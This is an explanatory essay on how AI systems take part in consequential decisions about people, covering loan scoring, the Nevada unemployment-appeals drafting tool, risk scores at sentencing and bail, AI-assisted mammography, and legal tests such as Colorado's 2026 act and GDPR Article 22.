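# Who decides and who can object: the roles of AI in consequential decisions

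## What a consequential decision is and what part an AI system can play in it

A consequential decision is a decision about a person that has legal effect or substantially affects that person's access to work, credit, housing, health care, education, benefits or liberty. Banks, employers, landlords, insurers, hospitals, welfare offices and courts make such decisions. Many of them now give part of the work to AI systems, which learn from past cases to predict, for example, whether a borrower will repay or whether a defendant will be dangerous on bail. The organisation that uses the system is the deployer, and the person the decision is about is the decision-subject. Some people think an AI system should only advise a human who decides, while others would let the system decide. Others think it matters more whether the decision-subject can get a bad decision changed than who makes it.

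### Which decisions count

Software makes many decisions about people, most of them trivial, so a rule about the serious ones has to define which those are. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines them by subject, naming seven covered domains: education, employment, the lease or purchase of a home, financial and lending services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and public benefits. A decision is consequential if it bears on a person's access to, eligibility for, selection for or compensation in one of these. A decision about price can also count, but only if the worse terms are likely to limit, delay or effectively deny access, as with a mortgage at a rate the applicant could never pay. According to the legislature's public summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the governor signed the bill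 on 14 May 2026 and its duties begin on 1 January 2027.

The act then excludes nine things. Several are minor: routine scheduling and customer-service triage, narrow procedural tasks, everyday academic administration, a spreadsheet that a person analyses by hand, and a tool that summarises a file without scoring or ranking anyone. The act also excludes advertising, search, content moderation, cybersecurity, anti-money-laundering controls, sanctions compliance and fraud prevention entirely, whatever the stakes for the individual. Its domains do not include criminal justice, so a judge who consults a risk score at a bail hearing is not making a consequential decision in Colorado's sense. Bail still belongs in any general account of the subject, since few mistakes harm a person more than a wrong decision about liberty. Such lists reflect political choices as much as principle. Zweifel-Keegan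 (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that California's regulations, which take effect on the same day, omit insurance and public benefits.

The British test depends instead on a decision's effect. Under the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, a decision is "significant" if it has a legal effect on the person or a similarly significant one. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the regulator, the ICO, gives examples. Granting or refusing a benefit, visa or permit has a legal effect, as does imposing a fine. Automatically refusing an online credit application has a similarly significant effect, but a video service's choice of what to recommend next usually does not. The guidance also covers effects on reputation and behaviour, so a children's game that profiles its players to keep them playing would probably qualify.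 In mid-November 2026 the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

The two approaches can treat the same decision differently. The ICO treats an automated freeze on someone's bank account for suspected fraud as potentially significant, because of its effect on the person's finances. In Colorado, the same freeze would probably fall under the exclusion for fraud prevention. A list lets a firm tell in advance whether it is in a listed business, such as lending. An effects test catches harms that nobody thought to list, but it is harder to apply, because the same decision may inconvenience one customer and seriously harm another. The ICO advises organisations that cannot confidently tell those customers apart to apply the safeguards to all of them.

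### The steps of a decision

A consequential decision is a chain of operations, and an AI system may perform one of them or nearly all. For example, a bank uses a model to estimate the chance that a loan applicant will repay, and it lends when the estimate is 0.60 or above. The model gives one applicant 0.58. (Real lenders usually expect far higher rates of repayment, but round numbers keep the arithmetic easy.)

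1. Gathering data: the bank collects the applicant's income, debts and repayment history.
2. Producing a score: the model turns that record into 0.58. If the model is well calibrated, about 58 of every 100 applicants with this score would repay.
3. Applying a threshold: 0.58 is below 0.60, which puts the case on the refusal side.
4. Acting: the bank declines to lend.
5. Telling the person: the bank informs the applicant, with or without reasons.
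6. Reviewing: someone looks at the case again and confirms or changes the result. Many cases never get this far.

Each step can go wrong. The file may contain a debt that belongs to a stranger with the same name, or the file may be accurate and the model poor. The threshold raises a different question because it is not a prediction. Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank 100 and a default costs it 150. At a score of 0.60, the expected gain (0.60 × 100) and the expected loss (0.40 × 150) are both 60, so the bank breaks even. At 0.58, it expects to gain 58 and lose 63, so it refuses the loan. Those amounts reflect the bank's interests and do not come from the model. A public lender that also valued the applicant's access to credit might set the threshold at 0.55 and, using the same model, approve the same applicant at 0.58.

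The system made the loan decision, even though the bank's managers had fixed the threshold. The ICO distinguishes between applying a rule and evaluating a person. When a business settles in advance which payment cards it will take, the business has made the decision and its payment system merely applies the rule. But when a lettings platform's system weighs a would-be tenant's letting history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour, and then allows or blocks the lease, the system is making a decision, because the outcome depends on an evaluation of the person. The loan is like the lease. Comparing the score of 0.58 with the threshold of 0.60 is mechanical, but the score is itself an assessment of the applicant that no human made.

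An employee's presence does not prove that the employee makes the decision. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the operators of a system, who feed it data and receive its output, from the executors, who make decisions informed by that output, and both from the decision-subjects. In the paper's loan example, the executors are the senior staff who set the lending rule, while the employee who meets the customer "simply communicates the decision". The roles can also overlap. In a medical case, Tomsett and colleagues debated whether the executor was the doctor who offers a treatment or the patient who accepts it. The loan applicant's role is clearer than the patient's, because he can turn down a loan but has no power to grant it.

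A system can also influence an outcome without deciding it. Colorado's act therefore covers any system whose output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result, for instance by scoring or ranking people, even where a human makes the final decision. There is still disagreement about how readily to presume such an influence. In October, Crenshaw (2026) urged the state's attorney general to narrow the presumption in the draft rules, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*.

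### One applicant, three arrangements

Suppose a loan officer sees the model's score of 0.58, reads the rest of the file and decides whether to lend. She may refuse, or she may lend because the applicant started a better-paid job last month, after the model's data were collected. This is decision assistance, in which the system gives information or a recommendation and a human decides the outcome. The description is accurate only if she has the power to lend at 0.58, because if her screen only lets her send a refusal letter, she is passing on the system's result.

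Without the officer, the system compares the two numbers and refuses the applicant within seconds, and the refusal stands unless someone reverses it. The system now has decision authority, the power to settle the outcome. The applicant, the model and the threshold are the same as before, and so is the result if the officer would have refused anyway. But nobody can depart from the score before the refusal takes effect.

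In another arrangement, the system still refuses automatically, but the applicant can have the case reopened. He writes that one of the debts on file is not his. A reviewer checks the claim, removes the debt and runs the model again. The new score clears 0.60, so the bank lends.

The officer's choice and the automatic refusal differ in who decides. Reopening a case concerns who can change the result afterwards. The bank could add it to either arrangement, so it is not a compromise between them on a scale from most human to least.

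| Who decides | Applicant cannot reopen the case | Applicant can reopen the case |
|---|---|---|
| The officer, who sees 0.58 | Her refusal is final | A reviewer re-examines her refusal |
| The system, which compares 0.58 with 0.60 | The automatic refusal is final | A reviewer re-examines the automatic refusal |

The top left cell is easy to forget. If a loan officer refuses an applicant on a bad hunch, without giving reasons or hearing his reply, the applicant is no better off than if software had turned him down.

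The ICO keeps the two matters apart in a very similar case. A retail bank's system decides whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit, and no human looks at the individual case unless the customer challenges the outcome. The ICO classes this as a decision without meaningful human involvement, which means participation, before the decision takes effect, by a person with the authority, information and training to change it. The possibility of a later challenge does not make the decision a human one. (The legal duties that follow from this classification are a separate matter.)

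An applicant who can reopen a loan decision can make the bank decide again, but he cannot approve the loan himself. How much this helps him depends on who reviews the case, what grounds they accept and how often they change the decision. Contestability is the degree to which a person affected by a decision can contest it successfully.

### Levels of automation

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, published a ten-level scale of ways to divide a task between a person and a computer. At the lowest level the computer gives no help. Further up it offers options, then recommends one, then acts if the person approves, then acts unless the person vetoes in time. At the top it acts alone and ignores the person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, refined the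 idea by splitting a task into four functions, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. They meant the model as a basis for choosing what to automate and how far, and they stressed that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing them.

This describes the loan decision much more precisely than saying that the computer decides. The bank may automate data collection and scoring in all three arrangements, and removing the officer raises the level of automation only for selecting the decision and carrying it out. But the scale does not capture the applicant's right to reopen the case, because adding that right does not change the level of any of the four functions in the original decision.

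The reason is that "the human" on these scales is the operator. That is enough for an undersea vehicle, because the operator is also the person who cares how the task turns out, and no one else is there to object. A loan decision also affects the applicant, who is not the operator and may want to object.

Newer scales for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by using software tools) also leave out the person affected by the decision. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The user is whoever issues the initial request, whether a human or another AI system. In a lending department, that is the bank or one of its staff. If the loan applicant counted as the user because he sent in the form, he would approve his own loan at the approver level. The survey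 *Defining AI Agents* (2026) finds that autonomy is measured by the agent's performance, the agent's role towards the user or the user's role towards the agent, none of which takes the affected person into account.

The scales' focus on the user suits their purpose as design tools, since Feng and colleagues want to help developers choose how much an agent should do without its user. But a position on the scale does not show whether a decision was fair to the person it affects. Even work that considers the people affected can treat them as secondary. *The human-AI relationship in decision-making* (2021) includes them in its account of the decision cycle and lists questions they might raise, such as why two similar-looking cases came out differently. But it treats the decision-maker as the central player, and the people affected as perhaps the hardest to investigate.

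### Three accounts of the proper role

The legal scholars Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms are not yet ready to handle and may never be. This is a central premise of the view that AI should only advise. But they also warn that humans often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output, which complicates any proposal simply to return decisions to humans. The legal scholar Aziz Huq is the main defender of letting machines decide. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he finds no general justification for such a right and proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Kaminski and Urban argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions after they are made, modeled on due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

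## Decision assistance: when the person advised by a machine still decides

A loan officer who sees a model's score for an applicant makes the decision only if her own judgment can change the outcome. Even if the bank gives her the final word, she can do little except follow the score if she has forty files to clear before lunch or if the screen shows her nothing else about the applicant.

### What the person needs in order to decide

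The officer needs the power to depart from the advice in either direction without asking permission. She also needs evidence that does not come from the model: the application, the payslips, perhaps a conversation with the applicant. Without that evidence, she has no grounds for thinking that 0.58 is wrong, so she can only follow the number or ignore it at random. Australian judges developed a version of this requirement for human advisers. In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale (2025) describes *Tickner v Chapman*, in which a minister had to consider submissions about land that First Nations women held sacred, and relied on a summary. Justice Burchett thought that staff could help the minister find out what the documents contained, but that he could not simply adopt their assessment of what the documents were worth. Pasquale accepts that no minister can read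 everything (a later case involved more than 700 pages of submissions), but asks that the decision-maker personally consider the arguments that could decide the case.

Evidence only helps people who have time to read it. In *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, the human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll points to lawsuits against American health insurers over denied claims, in which doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds reviewing each denial, too little time to read a medical record.

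To be competent, the officer should know how to judge a borrower and also what the model predicts, whose records it learned from and which facts it leaves out. If she knows when the bank last updated its data, she can see that a job the applicant started since then matters because the data does not include it.

Finally, there has to be a real chance that she will depart from the advice when she should. The bank can test this by slipping some files into her work for which it already knows the recommendation is wrong, and seeing how many she catches. If she catches none, she is only approving the model's decisions. This is a better test than counting her overrides, because she may be right to follow an excellent model nearly always, and an officer who overrides it often may be doing so on a whim.

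All of these conditions come in degrees. The legal tests of human involvement set their own minimum, which need not match them.

### Apparent and actual involvement

In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) distinguish whether a human is "in the loop" from whether one appears to be, which gives four combinations. By a human in the loop they mean someone with meaningful influence over particular cases after a machine has done the initial sorting, which excludes the programmers who built the system.

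| | A human can influence the case | No human can influence the case |
|---|---|---|
| A human appears to be involved | Manifest humanity: a doctor makes a diagnosis with the help of imaging software | Skeuomorphic humanity: a clerk delivers a result that she cannot change |
| No human appears to be involved | Faux automation: hidden workers type up receipts that an app supposedly reads by itself | Full automation: a lottery picks the winner |

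A skeuomorph is a design feature that imitates an older version of a thing, like the shutter click of a phone camera that has no shutter. A person can also be a skeuomorph. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues give the example of a motor vehicle clerk who turns someone away for bringing a digital insurance card instead of a paper one. Visitors who see a human face naturally assume that a good argument might help, but the clerk has no authority to make an exception.

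This harms the person at the counter, who overestimates the chances of an override and may spend her effort on someone who cannot help instead of looking for someone who can. It also harms the public, because people cannot debate whether to automate a service if they think humans still run it. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues do see a use for a human messenger. Many people would want a doctor, not a screen, to tell them that they are dying. But that preference has no bearing on who should make the prognosis.

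The matrix is clearest in extreme cases. As Brennan-Marquez and colleagues acknowledge, real involvement is a matter of degree, and the hard cases are those where a person has the formal power to decide but lacks some of the other things she needs.

### Nevada's unemployment appeals

In 2024 Nevada's employment agency had a backlog of more than 10,000 unemployment appeals, about 1,500 of them from the pandemic, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. To clear them faster, the agency worked with Google on a system that drafts the rulings. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes the procedure. The agency holds each appeal hearing by video. The system compares the transcript with relevant cases and with state and federal law, then recommends a decision. A referee, the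 state employee who rules on appeals, then checks the findings and the law. The system can recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim, as Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* reported.

The Nevada Independent reports in *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* that poor accuracy in testing delayed the tool's launch until 2026, by which time the backlog had subsided. Driscoll's article describes the tool as already in use. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, insists that the tool does not make the final decision, because a referee must sign each ruling before it goes out.

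The referee can depart from the draft, but his independent access to the evidence depends on whether he also conducted the hearing. Under the old procedure, the referee conducted the hearing and then wrote the decision. If the same referee now signs the draft, he has heard the witnesses and can compare the draft with his own impression of them. A referee who knows the case only from the transcript and the draft is much less able to check it. During testing, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and sometimes failed to gather information from all the documents. Sewell told The Nevada Independent that the agency had fixed both faults. Omissions are more dangerous than wrong citations, because a referee can look up a citation but will notice a missing document only if he knows the file.

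Referees also have little time for the harder cases. The agency expects the system to produce a ruling in five minutes and the referee to spend another 10 to 30 minutes checking it. Without the system, a ruling takes from 10 minutes to several hours. Half an hour is plenty for checking a statute, but it may be too short to decide which of two people is telling the truth about why a worker left her job, if that question used to take several hours.

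The contract with Google gives a rough way to tell whether the review is working. It requires the system to make decisions that state workers judge correct nine times out of ten. Suppose the drafts just meet that standard, so that 100 of every 1,000 are wrong. If the referees reject only 10 of every 1,000, they sign at least 90 wrong rulings. A rejection rate far below 100 per 1,000 would therefore show that the referees were missing most of the wrong drafts, though a rate near 100 would not prove that they were rejecting the right ones.

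A mistake at this stage may be hard to undo. Pasquale reports experts' warning that a Nevada district court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's, so a claimant could be stuck with a false finding that the referee never examined. On questions of fact and credibility, courts traditionally defer to whoever heard the evidence. If the referee adopts the system's account of the facts without weighing it, the court ends up deferring to the system.

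Pasquale cites the legal scholar Adam Samaha, who argues that rubber-stamping can be a sensible way to get decent decisions at a tolerable cost when officials have too much to do. That may be true of some of Nevada's appeals. But then the case for the arrangement depends on the accuracy of the drafts, and the state should defend it on that ground instead of pointing to the referee's signature.

### A risk score at sentencing

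Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His presentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that compares an offender with a larger group and rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten. Loomis scored as high risk on all three of its charts. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision. Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process.

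The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use such scores. Judges may not use a score to decide whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. A score may help a judge assess whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, but it must not be the deciding factor. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

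"Determinative" has at least two meanings here. The court probably meant that a score is determinative only if nothing else would justify the sentence. In a broader sense, a score is determinative whenever the sentence would have been different without it. If the rule barred that, scores could never change a sentence and there would be no point in showing them to judges, but the court clearly thought they could be useful, for example in picking out low-risk offenders who do not need to go to prison. If the other facts of a case would support either probation or prison, a high score might persuade the judge that probation is too risky. The score would then have changed the outcome without being determinative in the narrower sense, because the judge could still list independent reasons for prison. The rule governs the reasons that judges give, and a score can influence a judge a good deal without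 appearing among them.

Chief Justice Roggensack tried to sharpen the rule in a separate opinion. She wrote that judges may consider COMPAS by weighing it along with other factors, but may not rely on it, which she took to mean depending on it. The distinction is sound, but an appeal court cannot easily check which a judge did. In Loomis's case, the main evidence was the judge's own statement, at a later hearing, that without the score the sentence "would have been exactly the same". At the sentencing, he had told Loomis that COMPAS identified him as a high risk to the community.

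The judge may well have been sincere and still wrong about how the score affected him. A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *State v. Loomis* (2017), raises the problem of anchoring, the tendency to start from an available figure, however weak, and adjust too little. A judge who has seen a high score may give a longer sentence without realising that the score influenced it.

In most respects, though, the judge was better placed than the Nevada referee. He was free to disregard the score, and he had the criminal record, the facts of the offence and the arguments of both sides. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its own staff to disagree with the tool in about 10 percent of cases. But he lacked competence with the tool, as did the justices. The manufacturer treated the weights behind the scores as a trade secret. Justice Abrahamson recalled that the court had repeatedly asked the lawyers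 how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. She objected that her colleagues had refused the manufacturer's offer to file a brief.

The court's remedy was to require written warnings with each score. Judges would learn, for example, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised questions about whether it overstated minority offenders' risk. The Harvard comment argues that judges given such warnings know to be sceptical but not how sceptical to be. A judge who hears that a score may be too high needs to know by how much before she can correct for it.

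### Whether advice improves decisions

Someone can meet every condition for being the decision-maker and still decide badly. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of humans alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the combined systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the machine's output, so the experiments mostly tested decision assistance.

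They measured the differences in Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people without it, with a *g* of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, that puts the average assisted person ahead of about 74 percent of unassisted people. But people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, human or AI, with a *g* of −0.23. For tasks that involved choosing among fixed options, as most consequential decisions do, *g* was −0.27.

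The relevant comparison depends on what the deployer is free to do. If law or ethics requires a human decision, the alternative to assistance is an unassisted human, and people on average do better with assistance. If the deployer may let the machine decide alone, a combination that does worse than the machine is hard to justify on grounds of accuracy. Results also vary a lot among the experiments, many of which tested ordinary volunteers on artificial tasks.

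Much of the variation depended on whether the humans or the machine did better alone. When the humans were more accurate, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the machine was more accurate, the combination did worse than the machine (*g* = −0.54), though still better than the humans. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, and together they reached 69 percent. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, and together they reached 90 percent.

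Some simple algebra shows what the bird-watchers got right. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the machine is correct. The person who sees its advice corrects a share *c* of its mistakes, and spoils a share *s* of its correct answers by overriding them. The share that they get right together is

*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

This is higher than *a* only if the corrections outnumber the spoiled answers, which means that

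*c* / *s* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

For a machine that is right 73 percent of the time, the right-hand side is 0.73 / 0.27, or about 2.7. A person improves on it only if she corrects its mistakes at more than 2.7 times the rate at which she spoils its correct answers. In the bird task people easily exceeded this ratio, correcting at least 17 of the machine's 27 mistakes in every 100 pictures. With the hotel reviews they spoiled four more answers per 100 than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves.

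The ratio a reviewer must exceed to improve on a machine's accuracy rises steeply as machines improve. It is 9 for a machine that is right 90 percent of the time and 99 for one that is right 99 percent of the time. A reviewer who corrects 40 percent of mistakes and spoils 10 percent of correct answers raises a machine's accuracy from 73 percent to 76.5 percent, but lowers a better machine's from 90 percent to 85 percent. She is equally discerning in both cases, but the better machine gives her fewer mistakes to correct and more correct answers to spoil.

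This matters for language models, which have become far more capable since those experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. Their October 2026 data cover 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. The results were similar. People with generative AI did better than people without it (*g* = 0.53), but the combinations did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

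The second figure is less secure because it rests on only 171 comparisons, those where researchers had also tested the AI by itself. The agents may also have made mistakes, and humans checked just 30 papers at each stage. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to appear, so the models in them will often be older than those people now consult. Newer models will more often be better than the person they advise, which is when human overrides have tended to do harm.

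In the newer data, people gained more when the AI explained its output, whereas Vaccaro and colleagues had found in 2024 that explanations made no significant difference. Results were also better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task than when both attempted the whole. These are correlations across very different studies, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat them as ideas for future experiments.

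### Judges and automation bias

Decision assistance faces a harder test with real judges than with volunteers classifying birds. At a first hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge chooses between releasing an arrested person on a signature, with no upfront payment, and requiring cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial there of the Public Safety Assessment. This tool uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that someone will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one, and a fixed formula turns the ratings into a recommendation. The researchers calculated a recommendation in all 1,891 cases, showed it to the judge in about half, chosen at random, and counted how often the judge imposed cash bail.

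| Tool's recommendation | Cash bail when the judge did not see it | Cash bail when the judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Release on signature | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

The advice had a modest influence on the judge's decisions, toward cash bail in some cases and away from it in others, so the overall rate of cash bail barely changed. The judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in 30.1 percent of cases when the judge could not see the recommendation and in 24.5 percent when he or she could. Even when shown a recommendation of cash bail, the judge released almost half of those defendants on a signature.

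When a judge demands bail, nobody learns how the person would have behaved if released on a signature. Researchers can still measure whether a tool improves decisions by randomly assigning cases to be decided with or without it. For example, two groups of 1,000 defendants might each contain the same unknown number of people who would behave well if released. If the judge releases 700 of these well-behaved people without the tool and 720 with it, the tool has spared 20 people unnecessary bail, whatever the total number of well-behaved people. Researchers can directly count the released people who misbehave. Adding the change in unnecessary bail to the change in released people who misbehave, then dividing by 1,000, gives the change in the judge's error rate.

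In Dane County that change was close to zero. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement for any of the three kinds of misconduct, and no sign that the judge was overriding the tool in the right cases. They present these interim data as an illustration of the method, not as the trial's final result. The finding departs from the average pattern in the meta-analysis, in which a human who is better than the machine usually gains from its advice. The judge showed no significant gain, even though the tool on its own would have been harsher and less accurate than the judge.

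*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews other studies of judges, which also find that overrides are frequent and vary greatly in quality. In Virginia, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a tool meant to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. An offender's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted whether judges would depart from its advice. Departures associated with age, marital status and employment tended towards leniency, but Black offenders received longer sentences than the tool's advice implied, which suggests that some of the discretion was biased.

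Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied how 62 judges overrode an algorithm in bail cases and found that some judges did better than the algorithm. These judges seem to have made good use of facts the algorithm did not have, as they were less likely to release people when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will misbehave. Extra evidence therefore helps judges who can tell which facts matter and misleads the others.

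None of this looks much like automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Driscoll calls it one of the best-documented findings in research on how people work with machines, and he expects it to undermine the review in Nevada. Skip Daly, a state senator, made a similar prediction when he told The Nevada Independent, "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not show judges relying too much on risk scores. In Virginia, the tool's influence on judges shrank over time. In one laboratory study, volunteers who saw an algorithm's advice changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases.

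Automation bias should not be dismissed as a myth. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, warns that pairing judges with AI can produce both too much trust and too little. An average can hide both, since a judge might wrongly defer to the tool in some cases and wrongly ignore it in others. An agreement rate cannot reveal these errors, because following advice is a mistake only when the advice is bad.

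The form of the advice probably matters too. A judge given a risk score still has to reach a decision and explain it, so disagreeing with the score takes no more work than agreeing. Nevada's system gives the referee a finished ruling with the reasons already written, and a referee who disagrees has to rewrite it. We can therefore infer little about Nevada from the reassuring evidence about judges.

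### Where assistance worked

The strongest example of successful assistance comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram, the standard practice. In the other group, an AI system rated each mammogram for risk, sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas for them to examine. The radiologists still decided whom to call back for more tests.

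Screening with AI found 80.5 percent of the cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and produced no more false alarms. Cancers discovered between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The medical news site ecancer (January 2026) noted that, in interim results, AI had reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

The trial shows that AI assistance can beat a good human procedure on a decision with serious consequences. It did not include a group in which the AI decided alone, so it cannot show that the radiologists improved on the AI.

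The radiologists differed from the Dane County judge in three ways. They had the original image and the training to read it, so they could check a marked area themselves. The system also decided which cases warranted a second reader, instead of only offering a second opinion on every case. And radiologists can learn from their decisions, since further tests show whether a woman they called back has cancer, while a judge who demands bail never learns whether it was necessary. This feedback plausibly helps people learn when to override a machine, though the trial did not test that.

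### Workload and the cost of disagreeing

Deployers often adopt an AI adviser to save labour, but reviewing its output properly also takes labour. Clyde (2021) argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* that if there were enough staff to review automated decisions well enough to justify them as their own, those staff could make the decisions without the automation. On this view, human review is either superficial or cancels the labour saving.

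Checking a decision often takes less time than making one, contrary to what the argument assumes. A referee may need three hours to write a ruling from scratch but only 30 minutes to check a good draft, and the Swedish radiologists saved time because fewer mammograms needed a second reader. But Clyde is right about decisions in which judgment takes most of the time. If a referee spends two of his three hours working out whom to believe, he can skip those hours only by accepting the system's answer. Driscoll points out that the simplest appeals offer no time savings, because the review takes at least the ten minutes that the whole ruling used to take.

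Even a reviewer with enough time may go along with a draft he doubts if disagreeing brings him more work or risk than agreeing. Under Nevada's plan, according to the reporting that Pasquale quotes, a referee who agrees with the draft simply signs it. One who disagrees has to revise it, and the agency then investigates the discrepancy. The agency may only want to find out what went wrong with the system, but signing is still the safest course for the referee, because wrongly accepting a bad draft sets off no investigation. Driscoll adds that referees work for an agency whose director has publicly championed a $2.6 million tool, and that anyone who keeps rejecting its drafts will look like "the bottleneck". The Dane County judge did not answer to the makers of the risk tool, which may partly explain why he or she felt free to ignore it so often.

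An agency could reduce this imbalance. It could ask the referee to record a provisional outcome after the hearing and before opening the draft, which would also guard against anchoring. It could investigate a random sample of agreements along with the disagreements, so that signing a bad draft carried some risk too. Samaha has considered a similar idea, "thoughtfulness audits", but has doubts about it because rubber-stamping is hard to define and harder to prove, audits cost money, and the people who want them often lack the power to order them. Planted errors would avoid the problem of proof, because the agency would know which drafts were wrong and would only need to count how many the referee signed.

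## Where the law divides assisted from automated decisions

Several laws impose special duties only when no human really makes the decision. A bank may be breaking these laws if its software refuses a loan applicant on its own, but may owe him nothing under them if a loan officer weighs his file before refusing him. In the EU, the UK and California, the test is whether a human took a real part in the decision. Colorado's test depends on how far the system's output affected the result, so its act also covers a bank whose officer really does decide.

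### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22(1) of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Article 22(2) lists three exceptions. The automated decision may be necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law may authorise it with suitable safeguards, or the person may have given explicit consent. (A bank that relies on contract or consent must still let the applicant bring in a human and contest the result.)

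The automatic refusal at 0.58 falls under Article 22(1) because no human took part, and the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The bank therefore needs an exception. Consent is a weak basis, because it must be freely given, and an applicant who has no other way to get a loan has little choice. The bank would then have to show that automation is necessary for the contract. In guidelines from 2018, Europe's data protection authorities interpreted this requirement strictly, saying that automation is not necessary if the company could reach the same goal by effective but less intrusive means. They accepted that volume alone can make automation necessary, as when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for a job. On that reading, an online lender with thousands of applicants a day has a fair argument for necessity, but a small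 lender with three a day has almost none.

If the officer reads the file and can lend at a score of 0.58, the decision is not solely automated and Article 22 ordinarily does not apply. The 2018 guidelines require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. A bank therefore cannot avoid Article 22 by paying someone to click a button, even though a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. If the officer's screen only lets her send the refusal, she does not meet the requirement, and the decision is still solely automated in law.

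Human involvement comes in degrees, but Article 22 applies in full or not at all.

### When the score is itself the decision

In the loan example, the bank runs its own model. Many lenders buy the score instead, and in December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled on who makes the decision in that case. SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay and sells it to lenders. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and the general method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

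The Court disagreed (case C-634/21). Producing the score is itself an automated decision, it held, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score when it grants, refuses or ends a contract. The argument went roughly as follows:

1. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the word is broad enough to cover the calculation of a probability.
2. SCHUFA's software calculates the probability without human involvement.
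3. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score leads lenders to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The score therefore already affects the applicant significantly.
4. Any other reading would leave a gap. The agency knows how it produced the score but would not count as having decided anything, while the lender decides but cannot explain the score. The applicant could get the information from neither.

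The Court also settled an old argument about the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions. It held that Article 22(1) is a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they don't invoke it.

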